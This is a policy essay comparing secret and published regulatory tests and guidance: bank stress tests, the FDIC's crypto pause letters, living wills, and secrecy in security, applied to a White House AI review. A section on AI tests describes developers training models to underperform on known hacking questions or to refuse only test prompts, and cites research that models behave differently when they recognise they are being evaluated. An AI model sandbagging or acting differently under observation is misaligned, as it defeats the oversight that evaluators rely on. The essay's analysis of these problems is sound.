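Barr also objected that the new versions of the models were too lenient. In the 2024 or 2025 test, the changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last because the new revenue model relied partly on banks' own estimates. Even if he is right, leniency is a separate problem from publication, because a regulator can make its models strict or lenient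 whether or not it publishes them.

His warning that public comment would slow changes to the models is partly about disclosure. Answering comments takes staff time, and officials may avoid a difficult new model if they expect a long dispute. However, the Federal Reserve already phased in material changes over two years under the old system, so secrecy had not made changes especially quick.

Barr's complaint about the order of events is harder to answer. The Federal Reserve published the models while it was still asking whether publishing them was a good idea. If the comments had persuaded officials that disclosure was a mistake, they could have withheld future versions, but banks would already have seen the current ones. A regulator that is unsure can start with a summary or an old version and publish more later.

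### The outcome in 2026

The first round of comments on scenarios had a flaw in its timetable. The 2026 test still used balance sheets from 31 December, more than two months after the proposed scenario came out. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that this might give banks "a window to change their answers", for example by temporarily reshuffling their securities (Cook, 2026, *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*). In February, the Federal Reserve decided to keep the previous year's capital buffers until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments. Cook supported the delay partly because it reduced the incentive to game the 2026 test.

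Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented from the delay, calling it an example of the stagnation he had predicted because banks' requirements would no longer reflect their latest risks. He has a point, but a one-year delay while officials change the system is weaker evidence of stagnation than a delay that recurs every year.

The public could at least see how the comments had changed the scenarios. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Scenario Review of Comments* summarised the comments and explained the resulting changes, and its *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* listed the proposed and final data files side by side. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reported several changes based on comments and newer data, but the final scenarios were very similar to the proposed ones.

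All 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements in the June stress test. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected more than $708 billion in loan losses but a fall of only 1.6 percentage points in the banks' overall capital ratio. The results did not affect any bank's requirement, so they are a poor guide to how banks will behave once they know the test's models and have money at stake.

On 30 September, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the new system by a vote of 6–1, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Brazilian news site TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reported that Barr again opposed the changes because he expected them to weaken the test significantly. Each year, the Federal Reserve will invite comments on the scenarios and any material changes to the models.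 From 2028, it will also average each bank's two most recent results, which it expects to help cut yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing the total.

The final rules make the test harder to game by subjecting banks with large trading businesses to two global market shocks each year and counting whichever causes the larger loss. A contract that pays out in one kind of crisis may be worthless in the other, so a bank would need broader protection to improve its result. The 2025 proposal had asked for views on using several shocks. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reported that two provisions of the final framework came from public comments, which is some evidence that consultation can change a test.

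The 2027 test will be the first to set requirements using models that banks could read in full. Gaming will still be hard to detect, since a requirement might fall either because the bank has become safer or because it has learned to exploit the formula. A warning sign would be several banks buying more of an asset for which the published model predicts much smaller losses than their own models do.

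Barr proposes removing the reward for gaming the stress test by setting capital buffers with a fixed public rule and using the test mainly to help supervisors understand each bank's risks. Because the test would no longer set a legal requirement, its models could stay private even though its results would be public. However, a fixed rule would fit individual banks less well. Cook has suggested adding exploratory scenarios that do not set capital requirements, so that officials can look for unusual dangers.

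### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the model nobody updated

The usual warning about published stress tests comes from the US mortgage market. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee investors against losses on them. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to use a stress test to set how much capital they had to hold, and to make the model public. OFHEO finished the rule in 2001. The test simulated ten years of large changes in interest rates, with mortgage losses based on the worst regional experience in past data.

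Both companies were still passing the test in early 2008. That September, the government took control of them, and the Treasury eventually provided about $190 billion to keep them solvent. Barr cites the case as an example of a test that became formulaic and missed growing risks.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) examined OFHEO's model of 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. They found that OFHEO never updated the model's structure or coefficients while the rule was in force, even as new data on borrowers became available. The house price scenario was also too mild. Each mistake caused the model to seriously underestimate losses in the housing crash.

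Neither mistake depended on publication. A secret model with old coefficients and a mild scenario would also have underestimated losses on these mortgages, and OFHEO could have made the published model much more accurate by updating it every year. Companies that know a model's weaknesses have a reason to buy loans whose risks it underestimates, but Frame, Gerardi and Willen's explanation holds even if they didn't.

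There may still be an indirect connection, because OFHEO had written the model into a regulation. Changing it meant another round of rulemaking, and the original rule had taken nine years. That supports Barr's concern about slow procedures. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing a rule that requires it to re-estimate the coefficients every year with the latest data. Companies would know how the update worked, and officials would not need a new regulation each time borrowers' behaviour changed.

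The case should also worry supporters of publication, because outsiders had years to criticise OFHEO's rule and did not get it fixed. Some experts even found it reassuring. In *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard*, which Fannie Mae published, Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag (2002) estimated that the chance of a shock as severe as the one in the test was less than one in 500,000. Stiglitz had won the Nobel prize in economics the year before, so neither expertise nor access to the rule was enough to reveal the danger. Publication lets critics examine the model, but the regulator also needs someone whose job is to check it against new losses.

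### When economic theory favours secrecy

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, mathematically analyse the choice between publishing the regulator's model and keeping it secret. In their setting, a bank that knows the model can game it, but a bank that doesn't may avoid a risky investment that would be good for society, for fear of failing the test. For example, it might refuse to lend to promising new companies if it can't tell whether the regulator will treat the loans as moderately risky or terrible.

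A regulator can reduce that fear by making a secret test easier to pass, but then some bad investments will pass too. Leitner and Williams find that secrecy with an easier test is sometimes best, but that partial disclosure can be better if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital would do little damage. Risk appetite may favour disclosure because uncertainty does not deter a bank that is determined to gamble, but telling it which gambles are certain to fail the test may steer it away from those.

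Their argument is about how banks react to a given model, so it leaves out the possibility that outsiders will improve the model. A regulator has more reason to publish if it expects useful criticism from people outside the banks.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, explains when it helps to announce where an inspector will look. Imagine a road 100 miles long on which drivers gain $10 for every mile they speed. A police officer can watch one mile and fines every speeder there $200. If drivers know how many officers there are but not where, their expected fine for speeding on any given mile is:

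expected fine = $200 × number of officers ÷ 100

With ten officers, the expected fine is $20, so drivers obey the limit everywhere. Announcing the officers' positions would be a mistake, because drivers would then slow down for only ten miles. With two officers, the expected fine is $4, so drivers speed everywhere. Announcing the positions would then help, because drivers would slow down for two miles. Secrecy works better with more than five officers and announcement with fewer, although a larger fine would lower that threshold.

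Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning easy may study the whole subject if they don't know the questions, while students who find it very difficult may learn more if the teacher tells them what to study. Similarly, a regulator with many tests and serious penalties has good reason to keep its tests secret. A regulator that can run only a few tests and has little power to punish failure may achieve more by announcing the tests and making sure companies fix at least the problems they cover.

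The example assumes that every driver knows the speed limit. Lazear's argument for secrecy applies to where the police are. If the limit were secret too, careful drivers would have to guess how fast they may go.

### How AI tests go wrong

AI companies can game a test much as banks do, but they can also spoil one by accident. They train their models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include the test's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can let a model get a high score because it has memorised the answers.

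Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for signs that models had memorized material from a popular programming test. They gave models a description of a software fault and asked which file needed fixing, without showing them the project's code. The models did much better on projects in the test than on projects outside it, which suggests that they remembered some of the material. But the projects in the test are also well known, so the models may have learned more about them from other sources.

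Contamination affects different kinds of test differently. If a government tests whether a model can hack into computers, a model that remembers the answers will look more dangerous than it is. The developer may have to add unnecessary safeguards, but the public is no less safe. A developer that wanted to avoid a review would train its model to fail the known questions while keeping the underlying skill. If the government tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, the developer could train the model to refuse only the requests in the test. Both tricks resemble the bank's choice to buy only asset A.

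Many organisations therefore keep some questions private. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzles, publishes practice tasks and explains its rules, but it scores models on tasks they should not have seen. It uses a semi-private set to test commercial models, which usually run on the developer's servers, and a fully private set for competition entries that run without internet access. This gives outsiders a good idea of what the test measures without revealing the answers.

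Companies can game a test even when its questions are private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies had tried many private versions of their models on a popular ranking site and published only the best results. If luck typically moves a score up or down by two points, the best of 20 equally good versions will score nearly four points above their true ability, on average, even if the company has never seen a question. A regulator can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and counting all of them.

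Secrecy also makes mistakes in the questions harder to find. Humanity's Last Exam is a difficult test of academic knowledge. Its creators published most of the questions and kept some private to check whether models were memorising the public ones. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted nearly 30% of the answers. If the whole test had been private, only its creators and the people they chose could have discovered this.

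Another problem is that AI models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models records of tests and of ordinary use and asked which was which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer hidden actions against their instructions when made more aware of being tested, and more when made less aware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

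Even when the questions are private, a model may recognise that it is being tested because the situation seems artificial. Publishing many tests could make this more likely if future models learn from them what a test looks like. Regulators can respond by making tests more realistic and comparing the results with the model's behaviour after release. Some test creators also add a unique string of characters to their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data, but this works only if developers remove them.

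### Publishing the standard but not the questions

Volkswagen's diesel scandal shows why a regulator might publish the standard but keep the details of the test unpredictable. American pollution limits and the laboratory driving test were both public. Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test and turned the pollution controls on fully only while it was running. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on real roads and, because the legal limit was public, could tell that they were far above it. After the scandal broke in 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests they could not predict.

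An AI regulator could similarly publish a rule that a model must refuse to help users break into power plant control systems, even when they write in another language or claim to be engineers. It would then choose its test questions at random from thousands of requests the rule covers. A developer that knew the rule but not the questions would have to make the model refuse such requests in general.

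A test with more questions is more likely to catch a problem. Suppose a model helps with 2% of the requests it should refuse. A test of 20 random questions has about a two-thirds chance of missing the problem, while a test of 200 has only about a 2% chance. But if the developer sees the 200 questions first and fixes only those, the model will pass every time and still help with nearly 2% of the other requests.

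This approach avoids the worst gaming but hides the regulator's errors. The questions may be too easy, have wrong answers or ignore an important part of the published rule, and outsiders can't check them. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing old questions after it replaces them, if they would not help attackers. Researchers could then look for mistakes, much as they can study last year's stress test. The regulator would have to keep writing new questions, because developers could train their next models on the old ones.

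The approach also requires a standard that makes sense without the test. The White House framework does not appear to have one, because the order ties its threshold to a classified benchmark.

The fear of gaming is a reason to hide test questions from the companies being tested, but a poor reason to show those companies a document and hide it from independent researchers, who can't game the review but might find its mistakes. Officials have not said whether the companies at the August briefing have seen any of the benchmark. The order does let developers ask whether a model still in development qualifies, so a company could gradually learn where the threshold is by submitting several versions, without the public learning it too.

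## What happens when regulators give instructions in private?

When regulators give instructions in private, a company may not know what would satisfy them, and nobody else can tell whether the regulators have adopted a new policy. Bank examiners' findings about a single bank are confidential supervisory information, and banks are used to that. Problems arise when officials use the same private channel to set expectations for many banks. The FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, did this in 2022, when it began writing to banks that wanted to offer services in crypto assets (digital tokens such as Bitcoin).

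### The pause letters

The FDIC had originally planned to be more open. *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023), a report by the agency's inspector general, describes a 2021 plan to tell the public which crypto activities banks could engage in and what the FDIC would expect of them. In 2022, the agency switched to a "bottom up" approach. It would study individual banks' plans, give each bank its own feedback, and issue broader guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the OCC.

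On 7 April 2022, the FDIC published a notice asking the banks it supervised to report any crypto activities they had started or intended to start. It promised to respond "in a timely manner". By January 2023, it knew of 96 banks that were active in crypto or interested in it. But since March 2022, the FDIC had been sending some banks confidential letters, now known as pause letters, asking them to stop or not to expand their crypto activities. It asked some to "pause all crypto asset-related activities" and others to "not proceed with any crypto-asset activity".

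The FDIC (2025) later released one of these letters, dated 21 October 2022, with the bank's name removed. The bank wanted to let customers buy, hold and sell Bitcoin through a mobile app. It had presented the plan to the FDIC in May 2021 and sent more documents in April and June 2022. In August, it told the agency it had started testing. The FDIC sent another list of questions on 6 October and began an examination five days later. It then asked the bank to "refrain from providing this service to its customers" until the review was complete.

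The bank still had no decision more than 17 months after first presenting its plan. The letter gave no completion date, no standard for approval and no way to appeal. It also included a notice that FDIC rules prohibited the bank from disclosing the letter.

The inspector general found the same gaps more widely. The FDIC had not set a timeframe for reviewing what the banks sent or defined what would end a review. One bank asked for approval and learned that the process did not provide for a "non-objection", a statement that the regulator does not object to an activity. The FDIC still asked the bank not to proceed until it received feedback, even though that feedback would not amount to permission.

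According to FDIC OIG, the FDIC had also not finished assessing the risks. Officials had listed them without estimating how likely or how large they were. This is a more basic problem than slow paperwork, because officials who haven't decided how much risk is acceptable can't easily tell a bank when its plan is safe enough.

The FDIC accepted the inspector general's recommendations and promised to set timeframes for its replies by the end of January 2024. However, it planned to put the timeframes in an internal memo, and each would start only once the FDIC decided that it had enough information. It could therefore postpone a deadline by asking more questions.

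Outsiders could learn only part of this from the inspector general's report, because FDIC managers asked for the public version to leave out the number of banks that received letters and much of the description of the review procedure.

### How the letters became public

Coinbase, a large American crypto exchange, hired the research firm History Associates to request the FDIC's "pause letters" under the Freedom of Information Act. *Lawsuit reveals crypto "Pause Letters" issued by FDIC* (2024), a summary by the law firm Orrick, reports that Coinbase thought the letters could reveal a "deliberate and concerted effort" by regulators to "box crypto out of the banking system". The FDIC did not hand them over, and History Associates sued in June 2024.

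Coinbase has posted the court's orders on its website. In September 2024, Judge Ana Reyes ordered the FDIC to produce a Vaughn index, the kind of list that the White House's cyber office later produced for its AI records. In November, she ordered the FDIC to review 23 letters and release whatever it could. The FDIC released them in December with heavy redactions. After comparing four of them with the originals, Reyes wrote that the agency "cannot simply blanket redact everything that is not an article or preposition". The FDIC released the letters again on 3 January 2025. By then it had found two more, bringing the total to 25 letters sent to 24 banks.

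The judge was also unhappy with how narrowly the FDIC had interpreted the request. Axios' *Court warns FDIC of sanctions over crypto documents* (2025) reported that she asked the agency to justify its interpretation and warned of sanctions if it could not show that it had preserved the relevant documents. She later said that her remarks were based on a preliminary review and did not indicate how she would rule.

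Travis Hill became the FDIC's acting chairman that January. On 5 February, two days before a court deadline, the agency released 175 more documents (FDIC, 2025). According to the FDIC (2025), 111 of them concerned institutions other than the 24 that had received pause letters, so the letters were only part of its private correspondence about crypto. By 14 March, the agency had produced 185 documents totalling 752 pages, all partly redacted (FDIC, 2025).

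On 28 March, the FDIC (2025) withdrew the 2022 notice and said that banks could engage in permissible crypto activities without its prior approval if they managed the risks. Mayer Brown (2025) explained that this was a return to normal practice. Regulators usually let a bank start an activity and check its controls during examinations, and rarely make it prove beforehand that the controls are adequate.

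The public therefore saw the first letters almost three years after the FDIC began sending them, and only because a wealthy company paid for a lawsuit. Other requesters have waited longer. *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerns a 2019 suit over a report that the Justice Department withheld under the exemption for bank examination records. After three rounds of argument, the parties were still disputing whether the department could withhold the whole report.

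### Caution or an unannounced policy?

The FDIC had good reasons to be cautious in 2022. In May, TerraUSD, a token designed to keep a stable value, collapsed. Three crypto firms, Celsius, Voyager and Three Arrows Capital, went bankrupt in July, and the exchange FTX followed in November. Bitcoin fell from over $47,000 to less than $17,000 during the year. Some customers of the troubled firms could not withdraw their money, and some firms had falsely implied that the FDIC insured it. If the bank with the mobile app had launched it in late October, the launch would have come about two weeks before FTX failed.

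The FDIC also defended its handling of individual cases in its reply to the inspector general. It said most of the paused banks were no longer actively pursuing crypto, apparently because the market had changed. Of the banks still without feedback, it said, some had given up, changed their plans, or not sent the information it requested, while others had proposals so broad and complex that staff were still working on them.

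Critics believed the FDIC had an unannounced policy of keeping banks out of crypto. Paul Grewal, Coinbase's chief legal officer, told Congress that the letters were part of a wider "debanking trend" (Grewal, 2025). Hill, who had criticised the FDIC's approach before he took over the agency, said that banks' requests were "almost universally met with resistance". By his account, officials repeatedly asked for information, went months without replying or told banks to stop, until "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying".

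Coinbase had a commercial interest in this reading, and Hill wanted to change the policy. But the inspector general had found in 2023, under the previous leadership, that the procedure lacked deadlines and a defined end, so the criticism of it does not depend on Coinbase or Hill.

The reason so many banks gave up is less clear. Banks tired of waiting and banks frightened by FTX would both have told the FDIC that they no longer planned to offer crypto services. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare paused banks with similar banks that had reported crypto plans but received no letter. If both groups gave up at about the same rate, the market was probably the main cause. This comparison is difficult because the redactions keep outsiders from identifying the banks.

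Disclosure did weaken the suspicion that the FDIC was trying to shut the whole crypto industry out of banking. According to *History Associates Incorporated v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*, a case page on the legal news service Law360, the letters released in January 2025 paused banks' own crypto products but stopped short of scrutinising their decisions to provide traditional services to crypto-focused customers. The redacted passages might contain more, but the FDIC had kept secret some of its own best evidence that its policy was narrower than critics suspected.

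Both readings can be true. It was reasonable to ask banks to wait while crypto firms were collapsing, but a regulator that makes much the same request to 24 banks has a policy, even if it is unwritten. The FDIC could have published that policy without naming anyone. In January 2023, it took a strict view publicly when it joined the Federal Reserve and the OCC in stating that a bank issuing crypto assets or holding them for itself on an open network was "highly likely" to be acting unsafely. But that statement did not address the plan of the bank with the mobile app, because the bank's customers would have owned the Bitcoin.

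### Living wills and their hidden criteria

Large banks had a milder version of the same problem with their resolution plans, or "living wills", which explain how a bank could go through bankruptcy in an orderly way, without a government rescue. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large banks to file these plans with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. If the two agencies jointly find that a plan is not credible and the bank does not fix it, they can impose tougher capital requirements or limit the bank's growth.

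The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the process in *Resolution Plans* (2016). The Federal Reserve and the FDIC used separate but similar frameworks to decide whether a plan was credible. They had disclosed neither these frameworks nor their criteria for letting many smaller companies file simpler plans.

Banks at least received written feedback. According to the Federal Reserve's own history of the process, many of the plans filed in 2013 relied on unrealistic assumptions about how customers, investors and regulators would behave. For example, a bank might have assumed that foreign regulators would let its overseas branches stay open while the parent company was bankrupt. The FDIC's board found the plans of all eleven banks in the first group not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join that formal finding. A bank could therefore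 know what was wrong with its plan but not how much each fault mattered, or to which agency.

Banks also had little time to respond to criticism of their plans. American Banker's *Regulators Agree Living Will Process Is Flawed, Needs Changes* reported GAO's finding that the agencies took nine months on average to review plans that banks had to file every year. That would have left a typical bank about three months before its next plan was due. GAO recommended that the agencies disclose information about their frameworks and consider a two-year cycle, and warned that the lack of information could undermine public and market confidence in the plans.

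The agencies agreed, and they acted in the same month GAO published its report. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans* (2016) reports that in April they released their feedback letters to banks with limited redactions, having previously treated such letters as confidential. They also released a paper that publicly explained for the first time how they reviewed plans and reached their decisions. FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations* welcomed the disclosure of seven key elements that the agencies assess, but noted that the agencies still had separate processes and standards.

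Later changes made the system more predictable. A 2019 rule generally lets companies file every two or three years, according to GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies*. The agencies now distinguish "deficiencies", which could undermine a plan, from less severe "shortcomings", and tell each company which weaknesses it must address.

Hidden criteria probably did less damage here than in the crypto case because the rest of the procedure was clearer. Banks knew they had to file a plan and when it was due, and officials gave reasons when they disliked it. Banks could also keep doing business in the meantime, whereas a bank with a pause letter had to stop its crypto activity.

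### A public document with uncertain force

A document's legal force may be unclear even when it is public. In March 2013, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC published joint guidance on leveraged lending, which means lending to companies that already have a lot of debt, often to help investors buy them. The agencies warned that, in most industries, debt of more than six times a company's yearly earnings was a cause for concern. A banker could read this as advice to check such loans carefully or as a ceiling, but treating it as a ceiling was safer because an examiner would judge the result.

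In 2017, Senator Pat Toomey asked GAO whether the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn new rules. GAO decided on 19 October that it was a rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO Issues Opinions on Applicability of Congressional Review Act to Two Guidance*. ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2017) reported that GAO considered the guidance a general statement of policy, but the Act covers some policy statements too.

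Cleary Gottlieb's *GAO Determines Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance Is a Rule* (2017) pointed out that the decision could expose many other documents to challenge. Debevoise's *Leveraged Lending Guidance* (2017) explained that, under the Act, an agency must submit a rule to Congress before it can take effect. Bank regulators had rarely submitted guidance because they did not think the Act applied to it.

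Lenders wanted to know how this affected them. Kramer Levin's *What's Next for the Leveraged Lending Guidance* discussed whether the guidance was "still legally binding", even though it was supposed to be advice. GAO had decided only whether Congress should have had a chance to review the guidance, not whether a regulator could punish a bank for ignoring it.

The OCC and the FDIC withdrew the guidance on 5 December 2025, as the OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025) announced. They believed it had pushed leveraged lending from banks to lenders outside direct federal supervision, according to Nutter (2025). But the Federal Reserve had not withdrawn its own version, as White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* noted. Banks with different regulators could therefore face different expectations for the same loan. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged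 Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) called it an "open question" whether the remaining version, published more than twelve years earlier, had any legal effect.

But publication made the dispute possible, because a senator, an auditor and several law firms could all read the same text and argue about its status. A bank that received a pause letter could not have shown it to Senator Toomey without the FDIC's permission.

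### When private instruction makes sense

Regulators who prefer informal, private supervision argue that it is faster than writing rules and that they can adapt it to each firm. They also make the usual arguments that privacy encourages candour and avoids alarming the public.

The crypto case supports the claim that regulators can act faster in private, but only when they are stopping an activity. The FDIC sent its first pause letters about ten months before the agencies' joint public statement on crypto risks. If officials had needed to consult the public first, some banks might have launched products just as the market collapsed. But the FDIC then took much longer to decide what banks could do. Private letters made it easy for officials to tell banks to wait, and put little pressure on them to approve or reject the banks' plans.

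Tailoring instructions to each company also has value. Holding Bitcoin for customers, lending against it and selling it through an app create different risks, and one early rule for all three might have suited none of them. Living wills need even more individual attention, because each large bank has its own subsidiaries and debts. But the agencies eventually published a common framework for living wills and continued to send each bank its own feedback, which shows that a regulator can publish its criteria and still tailor its conclusions.

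The cases provide little evidence on whether publishing feedback makes banks less candid with regulators. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC continued their reviews after publishing feedback letters in 2016, and officials later told GAO that banks' plans had "matured". This is mildly reassuring, but banks may have become more guarded in unrecorded conversations.

The concern that publication will cause alarm is strongest when a regulator names a weak bank during a crisis. News in late 2022 that the FDIC had stopped a named bank's crypto business might have worried its depositors, even if the bank was sound. The living-will letters named banks and no run followed, but depositors have less reason to panic about a plan for a hypothetical bankruptcy than about losses today. The FDIC could have published its criteria without naming any bank.

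Private instruction is easiest to defend when it is temporary or concerns faults specific to one firm. An examiner who finds that a bank has left customer records unprotected should tell the bank privately and quickly. But if officials send similar letters to many banks, they have learned enough to write a general policy, and the case for keeping that policy private is much weaker.

### What an AI review could repeat

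Like the White House's AI review, the pause letters were formally voluntary, but a bank would think hard before refusing a request from the agency that examines it and insures its deposits.

The lack of criteria for satisfying officials could cause the most trouble. A developer whose model alarms officials may not know which change would satisfy them, particularly if their concern comes from a classified test. The FDIC's experience suggests that officials may not know either. Unless they have to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, they can keep asking for information without knowing which answer would be good enough.

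The executive order's 30-day limit is better than anything in the pause letters, but it is unclear when the 30 days start. If they start only once officials are satisfied with the developer's submission, the limit has the same loophole as the FDIC's promised timeframes. Officials could close the loophole by starting the period on the day they receive the model and letting the developer proceed on day 31 unless they object in writing. An understaffed office might then miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through. Allowing a short extension with written reasons would reduce that risk and still prevent months of silence.

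Written reasons would also help with appeals. The bank that could not get a "non-objection" had no refusal to challenge. Similarly, a developer that delays a launch after a worrying phone call would have no decision to appeal, even if the White House created an appeal procedure.

Unlike the banks, AI developers have been free to tell the public about the government's instructions. OpenAI disclosed that it had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the restriction ended within two weeks. The publicity may not have hastened its end, but it let customers and members of Congress ask how long the restriction would last. A nondisclosure term in the White House framework could take away this freedom, and outsiders would then not know whether a developer that says nothing about a delay is silent by choice.

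## Would publication help attackers or foreign rivals?

Publishing the government's hacking tests would probably help attackers and rival states, but publishing who decides, by what deadline and for which broad kinds of model would help them little. Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical plants, pipelines and banks have all had to work out what an attacker could learn from their rules. Most published the general requirements and restricted access to the details, though they differed on how much to publish.

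### What a rival could learn from the tests

If the classified benchmark contained 200 simulated break-ins, with 150 on office networks, 50 on power grids and none on satellites, a rival state that obtained the list would see what American officials worry about. It might also guess that they can't yet measure a model's skill at attacking satellites, and concentrate its own efforts there. Hickok (2026), who criticizes the secrecy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, agrees that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits (ways of using software flaws to break into systems) the government can detect.

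A rival could also use the tasks to train its own models. Developers can improve a model's hacking skills by having it attempt thousands of automatically scored tasks, and a good benchmark provides a ready-made set. If any task relied on a real flaw that nobody had fixed, criminals could exploit that flaw immediately.

Reed Albergotti argues in Semafor that early review mainly gives the government a head start in cyber attack and defence. If the NSA learned in June that a model due out in July could break into a common type of router, it would have a month to protect American networks or break into someone else's. Announcing the finding would end that advantage.

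Albergotti compares today's AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and research to become safe. The comparison supports more openness than he wants, because accident investigators publish their findings and the whole industry learns from them. He also writes that the private sector knows much more about AI safety than the government does. If so, most of the people who could notice a missing or badly designed test work outside government.

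The White House's cyber office made a much broader claim of "grave damage" in October. According to Bot Mutiny, the claim covers the framework itself and the messages about trusted partners, neither of which is the benchmark. The phrase doesn't quite match any of the three usual classification levels, which a 2009 executive order defines by "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage".

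Officials could still argue that harmless facts become dangerous when a rival combines them, which lawyers call the mosaic theory. A list of trusted partners is a plausible example. A thief could use it to find the least protected organisation with a copy of an unreleased model, and a criminal could use it to see which power companies had received no early warning of the flaws the model finds. That is a good reason to withhold some names, but it does not justify withholding a deadline or a right of appeal.

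Foreign AI companies could not use a published framework to evade the review, because they do not take part in it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework depends on voluntary cooperation and was never going to cover advanced open models from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. China could still learn about American priorities and methods from the framework, so the security case for secrecy depends on how much the framework reveals about them.

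### When secrecy protects a system

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system, as long as the enemy did not have the key. Armies could not rely on hiding a machine that thousands of soldiers used, but they could change a short key every day. Under what is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, security should not depend on secrets that are hard to keep and expensive to replace. The principle does not require publishing everything, and governments often keep their military ciphers secret as additional protection.

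Applied to the AI review, the principle suggests being open about the general method but keeping individual test questions secret, since officials can replace them after a leak. The principle fits imperfectly because a computer can generate a new key instantly, while experts may need months to build a realistic simulation of a power company's network.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire compares how much disclosure in general helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. This gives four combinations, and the table adds examples.

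| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain: a fact everyone can already look up | Open source: a flaw that many programmers can quickly repair |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military: the route of a wartime convoy | Information sharing: a new attack method that other potential victims need to know about |

*Transparency in Jeopardy*, Swire's book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the example of a convoy. Publishing its route helps enemy submarines and does nothing for the sailors. By contrast, publicising a flaw in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, lets programmers fix it and warns users to install the fix.

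Secrecy also works better against a first attack than against repeated ones. Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* gives the example of a military base that hides its booby traps. An attacker may get only one chance to find them, whereas a hacker can test a firewall all day with almost nothing to lose. If each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing a hidden defence, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of exposing it.

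The benchmark is more like the booby traps than the firewall, because a Chinese laboratory can't keep submitting models to the NSA to see which ones it flags. Secret test questions could therefore stay useful for quite a long time, although the American companies that can submit models could leak them.

According to Swire, secrecy suits a military setting because commanders know who is on their side and can order everyone to adopt a better defence. Disclosure is more useful when there are many defenders whom nobody can reach privately or command. Defenders such as hospitals, water companies and small software firms fit the second description. Hickok points out that many security professionals who protect critical infrastructure will not know what the government's tests cover.

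### Can officials keep the secret?

Withholding a document has little security value if rivals can easily learn what is in it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited multiple sources in describing the framework's definition of a covered model on the day of the August briefing. A foreign intelligence service could presumably learn at least as much as a reporter. Axios also reported that the framework explicitly leaves released open models unrestricted. That provision seems to be of little use to a rival, but small developers of open models would have been glad to know about it.

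Even much better protected material often leaks. *The Implausibility of Secrecy* (Fenster, 2014) argues that government secrecy frequently fails, citing WikiLeaks and officials who pass flattering secrets to reporters. In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely believe came from the NSA. Within a month, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. The NSA had reportedly known about the flaw for years before telling Microsoft.

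Leaks are a reason to keep fewer secrets and protect them better, but they don't justify publishing an unrepaired flaw, since even a few weeks of secrecy can give a hospital time to install an update.

### Nuclear and chemical plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes the kinds of attack that a nuclear power plant must be able to resist, but not their size. Its "design basis threat" rule, revised in 2007, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may work in several teams and may have help from an employee. They may carry automatic weapons and explosives, use vehicle bombs on land or water, or attack the plant's computers. The NRC keeps the specifics in protected guidance. Operators need them to plan their defences, so the NRC shares them with plant staff who have clearance and a need to know.

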